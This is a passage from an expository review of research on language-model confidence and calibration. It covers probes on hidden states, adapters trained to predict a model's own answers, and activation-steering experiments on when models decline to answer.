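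*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a probe on a looped model, which runs the same layers several times. The probe was trained to predict which multiple-choice option an answer would end on, using hidden states from before the answer appeared. For 155 answers that turned out wrong, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model went on to give only 17% of the time. When two answers to the same question ended on different options, the probe matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which is consistent with chance. About 88% of the gradable answers were right, so the probe may have recovered the model's usual answer to each question, with little information about the particular attempt. A standing belief that occasional slips do not reflect would produce this result, but so would a learned association between a question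 and its usual answer.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that a model will be calibrated when it can easily learn to predict its distribution over meanings from the question alone. They tested this in more than 650 experiments on four datasets, with 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Base models that answered immediately were nearly all well calibrated, whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version tuned by imitation were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training.

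Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested self-prediction directly using adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. Their adapters had rank 8, so each change to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension is 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that adds about 66,000 weights to the original 16.8 million.

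Researchers sampled 50 of a model's answers to each GSM8K question and reduced each answer to its final number. They then trained an adapted version of the model to write that number immediately after the question, and tested it on 2,000 held-out questions. When the original model had reasoned step by step, the adapted model had to predict the outcome without that reasoning.

The measure of success is the gap between the adapted model's log loss and the lowest loss possible, which is the semantic entropy of the original model's answers. If $p_\phi$ is the adapted model's distribution and $b$ is an answer sampled from the original model and reduced to its meaning, then

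$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\phi(b \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{SE}(x)\big]$$

Suppose the original model gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, and the adapted model predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.94 nats and the entropy is 0.90, so the gap is 0.04. A perfect prediction has a gap of 0, however widely the answers vary.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the gap and the calibration error for Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They tested each model with three answer styles: a short answer, a sentence, and step-by-step reasoning. Of these 15 configurations, those with small gaps also had small calibration errors. Both were large for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model's sentence answers.

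This agrees with the theory, but most of the pattern comes from the difference between reasoning and answering immediately, and reasoning could affect calibration in other ways too. The measured gap may also be too large where answers vary most. If the researchers estimated the entropy from the proportions among 50 samples, the estimate would be too low on average. For 20 equally likely answers, this would add about 0.2 nats to the gap. The adapter also changes the model's weights, so its success shows that self-prediction is easy to learn from what the model already computes, but not that the original model makes such predictions.

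Even perfect self-prediction is not the same as confidence that an answer is true. A model asked to pick a random number from 1 to 6 might choose each one equally often. An adapter could learn those frequencies exactly, although no number is correct. A model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would also be easy to predict, even though the answer is wrong.

Researchers have found it easier to predict a model's behaviour from its hidden states than to predict whether its answer will be correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state probe for correctness did at most 3 percentage points better than the best prediction from features of the prompt, including the question's category, and that difference was within the noise. The paper's explanation is that the model decides whether to refuse, so its state must encode that decision,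 whereas correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which the model need not represent. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) also uses probes on the prompt to predict a model's later behaviour, and lists forecasting its wrong multiple-choice answers among the method's limits.

### Changing the state

A credence should guide action as well as correlate with it. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use therefore concerns how altering a model's internal state affects its behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this for decisions about whether to answer in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

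They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, the model had to pick an option, and its confidence was the probability of the option number it chose, rescaled with a fitted temperature. This is close to a cluster probability for a question with a fixed list of answers. In the second phase, the model could decline to answer by choosing a fifth option. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these choices much better than the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. Each extra 0.1 of confidence made declining about 12 percentage points less likely.

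The researchers then used activation steering to alter the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 correct answers for which the model gave its best option a much higher probability than the option to decline, and 25 for which the margin was small. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states gave them a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the states while the model processed 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. It declined 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered at those settings was 59.2% and 53.7%, respectively.

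The state therefore affects the decision to answer, but the experiment doesn't establish that the state is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues defined the direction partly by the probability of choosing "5", the option to decline. Adding it could make the model less inclined to write "5" without making it surer of its answer. They tried to separate these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of the shift is the rise in the best option's probability minus the rise in the probability of "5". Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when "5" had the highest probability. The measure therefore nearly restates the outcome, and a higher value could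 reflect either greater confidence or a weaker tendency to decline.

A last phase comes closer to the test that Kalai and colleagues' proposal suggests, in which the threshold where a model stops answering reveals its credence. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. A model with a credence of 80% that followed the instruction would switch at a threshold of 80%. GPT-4o's behaviour fitted a different rule. With all numbers in percent, the threshold at which it declined half the time was roughly

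$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

GPT-4o used something related to the measured confidence but declined far more often than the instruction required. At a measured confidence of 80%, it switched to declining at a threshold of 46%, and at 100% it switched at 82%. The confidence scale depends on the temperature that the researchers fitted, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o, so a different temperature would have changed the rule. The multiplier was 1.49 for a Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma hardly ever declined under the original instructions, so the researchers had another model reword them 20 times and kept the version that produced the most refusals at a threshold of 100%.

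Probes on Gemma's hidden states raise a further problem for treating one number as the model's credence. The state just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in the rescaled probability and 39% of the variation in the confidence Gemma stated when rating its answer. Across the four models tested, these two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict refusals after the researchers controlled for the other. If both express one credence, at least one does so imperfectly. If they express different states, a bridge principle would have to explain why the output probability, rather than the stated confidence, is the credence.

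When Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma at the end of the question, before it had read the four options, they could predict almost none of the variation in either measure. Gemma's confidence in this task therefore seems to have formed as it read the options. This need not conflict with the probes that worked at the end of open questions, because you can't tell from a question such as who won an obscure award how easy the wrong options will be to rule out. But it is evidence against the idea that Gemma already had a degree of belief that the multiple-choice format merely brought out.

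The steering experiment used multiple-choice options, and neither Kossen and colleagues nor Nakkiran and colleagues altered the hidden states behind the spread of open answers. Ashuach and colleagues suggest steering as the next step for their correctness signal. An experimenter could test semantic entropy in the same way, by pushing a model's states along a direction that a probe associates with high entropy and that does not involve the option to decline. On the credence reading, Canberra's share of the answers should fall, and the model should also decline at lower thresholds and state less confidence in Canberra. If only the share fell, the state would control how varied the answers are without affecting how sure the model is.
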